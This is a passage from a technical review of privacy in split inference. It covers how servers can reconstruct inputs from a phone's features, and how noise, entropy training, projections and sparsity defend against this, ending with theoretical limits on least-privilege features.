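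Other fields have tried to discourage or defeat averaging. *CREDIT* (2026), which protects models from being copied, points out that an attacker with a limited number of queries wastes them by repeating the same one. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) assumes that a service will limit or log repeated queries. Neither argument helps in split inference, because the server can collect what the phone sends without making any queries. *RobPI* (2026), which adds noise to a model's outputs, found that noise with a non-zero mean defeated an averaging attack. If such noise were added to features, an attacker who has the phone's software could measure the mean on their own inputs and subtract it.

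A phone can also fix the noise for each input, for example by generating it from a secret key and the input. Every release of the same photograph is then identical, so averaging 100 of them does not reduce the noise. But the server can tell when someone sends the same photograph again. Also, a photograph taken a moment later has slightly different pixels, so it gets new noise although its features are almost the same, and the attacker can average the two to reduce the noise. A fitness tracker that sends a 128-reading window after every 10 readings always has this problem, since each reading appears in about 13 windows.

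The noise must differ between inputs and depend on a secret. If the phone added the same noise e to every input, the server could subtract one release from another to cancel the noise: (z₁ + e) − (z₂ + e) = z₁ − z₂. If the input determined the noise by a public rule, an attacker could compute the noise for each candidate input, add it, and check whether the result exactly matched the release.

A client can easily add noise to a trained network's features without the server's cooperation, as *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) describes, but noise hides useful detail as well as private detail. With the first 35 layers of a ResNet-50 on the phone, *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) found that noise and dropout reduced both the quality of the attack and the classifier's accuracy. The amount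 of noise mattered much more than whether it was Gaussian or Laplacian. With text, CAPE and DP-Forward could preserve accuracy at classifying film reviews but left the model unable to find names.

### Training features to need less noise

Xia and colleagues used their conditional-entropy formula to train networks whose features lose little when the phone adds noise. For example, the features of smiling faces might cluster around 10 and those of other faces around 0, with faces within a cluster differing by about 1. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the server can still tell the clusters apart, but the noise blurs the differences between individual faces.

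Before each pass through the training data, the method fits three Gaussian clusters per class to the noisy features. For each batch, it assigns every picture to the nearest cluster, updates the cluster's spread, and adds the estimated leak to the training loss. Training therefore shrinks the spread within clusters while the classification loss keeps the classes apart. The method adds no work for the phone after training, and developers can combine it with other defences.

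Xia and colleagues put the first two layers of a VGG11 network on the phone for CIFAR-10 and FaceScrub (celebrity faces), and the first four layers of a ResNet-20 for TinyImageNet (small, varied photographs). The attacker knew the phone's weights and had all the training data. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the MSE of an inverse network on new pictures. The bottleneck narrows the features to eight channels, and all the other defences in the table include it.

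| Defence | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9, 0.0014 | 53.7, 0.0022 | 86.7, 0.0011 |
| Bottleneck only | 90.9, 0.0041 | 52.8, 0.0103 | 85.1, 0.0025 |
| Bottleneck and entropy training | 90.7, 0.0058 | 52.3, 0.0136 | 85.0, 0.0035 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 87.8, 0.0336 | 51.0, 0.0224 | 80.1, 0.0155 |
| Noise, adversarial and entropy training | 87.6, 0.0355 | 50.9, 0.0271 | 80.3, 0.0211 |

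Entropy training raised the attacker's error with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaged over seven defences, the increase in error was 12.9% on CIFAR-10, 17.7% on TinyImageNet and 40.1% on FaceScrub. Most of the protection, and most of the loss of accuracy, came from the noise and adversarial training it was added to. Xia and colleagues used two attacks, an inverse network and a GAN-based one. Neither cleaned the features first, a step that had weakened earlier adversarial defences.

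The protection also depends on how often the phone sends the same input. When the variance within a cluster equals the noise variance, one release leaks at most ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats, in each direction of the features. Averaging 100 releases cuts the noise variance to a hundredth, which raises the limit to ½ log 101, or 2.3 nats. A developer should therefore test the attack on both single releases and averaged features.

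### Sending fewer numbers

A phone that sends fewer numbers may reveal less, but only if those numbers leave out private detail. In *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2022) kept only the very lowest frequencies, the opposite of Deng and colleagues' filter. The phone first runs a small U-Net, which redraws the photograph so that evidence of a smile survives the filter. Jeong and colleagues trained the U-Net to hide gender, then trained new attackers on its output.

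Filtering ordinary photographs in this way worked badly, with 63.7% accuracy for smiles and 76.5% for the attacker's detection of gender. The U-Net without the filter reached 93.1% for smiles but let the attacker detect gender 87.2% of the time. With both, smile accuracy was 93.3%, the same as on the original photographs, and gender accuracy fell to 61.6%, about four points above the 57.4% the paper gives for guessing. The PSNR of reconstructed faces fell from 22.2 with the U-Net alone to 12.5 with both. The drawback is that the developer has to choose the task and the private attribute in advance.

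*LightSplit* describes a simpler way to send less data in split learning, where phones and a server train a network together. It covers attacks during training, when the server sees features of the same pictures in every round, but not attacks on a finished network. Before training, the server picks a random set of perpendicular directions and sends it to every phone. In a ResNet-18, each phone projects its 4,096 features onto 512, 256 or 128 of these directions and sends only the results.

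Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so the server can still tell classes apart, but it can also tell apart two pictures of the same class. The method therefore adds a penalty, called within-class compaction, on the distance between each picture's released numbers and the average for its class. If this worked perfectly, all cat pictures would produce the same released numbers, and the server could learn only what a typical cat looks like.

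The projection has to stay the same throughout, unlike noise, which needs fresh randomness. If a phone used a new random projection for each release of the same features, eight releases of 512 numbers would give the server 4,096 independent equations, enough to solve for all 4,096 features.

Against SDAR, an attack that trains an imitation of the phone's layers together with a decoder, the projection to 512 numbers lowered the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.83 to 0.52. Moderate compaction lowered it further to 0.37, but ten times more compaction raised it to 0.53, although the LPIPS score kept worsening for the attacker. A trained compression layer of similar size leaked much more, with an SSIM of 0.68. The projections reduced accuracy by 3% to 6% of the original 87.2% on CIFAR-10, and by 5% to 14% of the original 59.5% on CIFAR-100. The accuracy and attack tests used different set-ups,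 so the results don't show how one network would perform on both measures.

A third attack, UnSplit, gave less useful evidence. Its reconstructions were black, with the same error at every compression level, at every compaction strength and for five new random projections. This suggests that the attack failed to run properly on projected features. The paper offers no formal guarantee and warns that sending fewer dimensions does not ensure privacy, because an attacker with a good generative model can recover pictures from few measurements.

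### When the positions give the input away

In many networks, most features are zero or close to it, so a phone can save bandwidth by sending only the largest values and their positions in the full list. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, August 2026) showed that the positions alone reveal almost as much about the input as the positions and values together.

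Suppose four features each respond to a bright spot in a different corner of a picture, and their values are (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.7). A phone that keeps only the two largest values sends 0.9 and 0.7 with their positions, 2 and 4. An attacker can learn which two corners are bright from the positions alone, but almost nothing about the picture from the values alone.

Hoefler and colleagues split a ResNet-18 about halfway through and kept the largest 5% of its features. They sent the positions and the values separately and trained an inverse network on each. For faces, they then used a face-recognition network to try to identify each person among 211 candidates, using different photographs of the same people. Random guessing would be correct 0.47% of the time.

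| What the phone sends | Task accuracy on varied photographs (%) | SSIM of the reconstruction | Task accuracy on faces (%) | Faces matched to the right person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1 | 0.559 | 75.0 | 38.4 |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 52.2 | 0.435 | 74.0 | 24.9 |
| Positions only | 49.8 | 0.428 | 63.0 | 24.5 |
| Values at random positions | 16.2 | 0.145 | 20.0 | 1.1 |
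| Random positions, no values | 15.5 | 0.142 | 18.0 | 0.6 |

Hoefler and colleagues trained the inverse network only on people it was not tested on, so it could not have memorised the test faces from other photographs of the same people. It still matched 20.8% of the faces from the positions alone, about 44 times the rate of guessing.

The positions of the kept features take up few bits. For faces, the phone keeps 5% of 4,608 features, and listing which ones it kept takes at most about 1,320 bits, compared with about 74,000 for all the features at 16 bits each. But singling out one person among 211 takes fewer than 8 bits, so a large reduction in data can still leave far more than an attacker needs.

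The result depended heavily on the attack. A white-box search for a matching face reached an SSIM of 0.076 from the positions, while the inverse network reached 0.751. The search works by making small adjustments to a picture, and most of these don't change which features are among the largest. On the varied photographs, even an inverse network trained on 100 pictures did better than the search.

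Hiding the positions is difficult because the server needs them. Moving the values to new random positions each time removes almost all of the leak but also almost all of the accuracy. If the phone always uses the same positions, they reveal nothing about the input, but the values still do. Anyone testing a sparse design should attack the positions alone, the values alone, and both together, and report bits instead of the number of values sent.

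### Why useful features leak

On FaceScrub, the two defences that add noise lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.6 points. Xia and colleagues, who ran the tests, suggest this is because facial features are closely tied to identity, which the network had to recognise. If so, removing the information an attacker would use also removes information the server needs.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that this kind of conflict is much more general. "Least privilege" is an old security principle that a program should get only the access it needs. Several researchers had hoped to train features that follow it by containing only what the task needs.

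The answer itself can already leak private information. In a collection of labelled faces called LFWA+, the label "attractive" is correlated with gender, so a server that learns one can guess the other a little better. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and don't count it against the features. Let Y be the task's label, Z the features and S any attribute of the person. Features satisfy the least-privilege principle at level γ if, for every possible S,

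$$\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of }S\text{ from }Z\text{ and }Y\text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of }S\text{ from }Y\text{ is right}]}\;\le\;2^{\gamma}$$

They proved that the same number then limits how useful the features are:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of }Y\text{ from }Z\text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of }Y\text{ without }Z\text{ is right}]}\;\le\;2^{\gamma}$$

If half of the people are smiling and the server detects smiles with 90% accuracy, the features make it 1.8 times as accurate as guessing. There must then be some attribute that an attacker can guess correctly at least 1.8 times as often as they could from the label alone. At γ = 0.1, the server's accuracy could be at most 53.6%.

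The theorem assumes that labels are uncertain, so any input could have received any label. Suppose ten people appear equally often among the pictures labelled "smiling". Nine have broad smiles and one has a faint smile. The label alone lets an attacker name the person 10% of the time. Good features also show whether the smile is broad or faint, because people almost always label a broad smile as smiling but disagree about a faint one. An attacker who sees a faint smile then knows who it is, and one who sees a broad smile has nine people to choose from. Overall, the attacker is right 20% of the time.

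The theorem doesn't apply if the input always determines the label, because the phone could then do the classification itself and send only the label. The analysis in *LightSplit* assumes that the input determines the label, which is a common assumption in machine learning. Stadler and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic for labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", which depend on someone's opinion.

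The theorem covers every attribute, however contrived, and it limits a ratio, so the leak it guarantees may be tiny. Suppose that one label in a billion is wrong and the features reveal only the correct label. The theorem still applies, but the features could merely raise an attacker's chance of guessing some attribute from one in a billion to two in a billion. The guaranteed leak therefore matters most for tasks where labels are often in doubt.

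Stadler and colleagues found larger leaks. They trained networks on 12 attributes from LFWA+, one at a time, and gave the attacker the last layer's features and a fifth of the photographs with their labels. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked by a larger factor than the task gained. For example, a network trained to detect smiles made it easier to tell whether someone was white. Training the networks to hide the attribute that leaked most reduced its leakage, but another attribute then leaked more than the task gained.

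They also showed that any transform with local differential privacy at level ε, measured in bits, satisfies the least-privilege principle at γ = ε. The same limit on usefulness applies to both, so they conclude that least privilege can't avoid the loss of usefulness that differential privacy causes, as some researchers had hoped it would. The two may still differ in how much usefulness they lose in practice, because a transform can satisfy least privilege, the weaker condition, without satisfying differential privacy.

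No published paper seems to dispute the proof, but a designer can avoid its conclusion by aiming for a weaker guarantee. Stadler and colleagues suggest that protecting only those attributes that an attacker could efficiently identify might allow a better trade-off. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) requires only that the features be statistically independent of one sensitive variable named by the designer, which does not guarantee protection for other attributes.

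A designer can also ask the server for a less detailed answer. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this on artificial data, where one variable decided the class and another affected only its probability. When a narrow network was trained to predict only the class, an attacker could not recover the second variable. When the same network was trained to predict probabilities, the attacker became 27 percentage points better at identifying the exact probability level, which depends on both variables. A wider network leaked more, even when it was trained to predict only the class.

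Returning a coarser answer helps against outsiders too. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* recommends a broad category or a rounded score instead of a full list of probabilities. In ordinary split inference, however, the server computes the full answer before anyone can round it. The version of split learning in *LightSplit* avoids this by keeping the network's last layers on the phone, although a server with its own labelled examples could train replacements.
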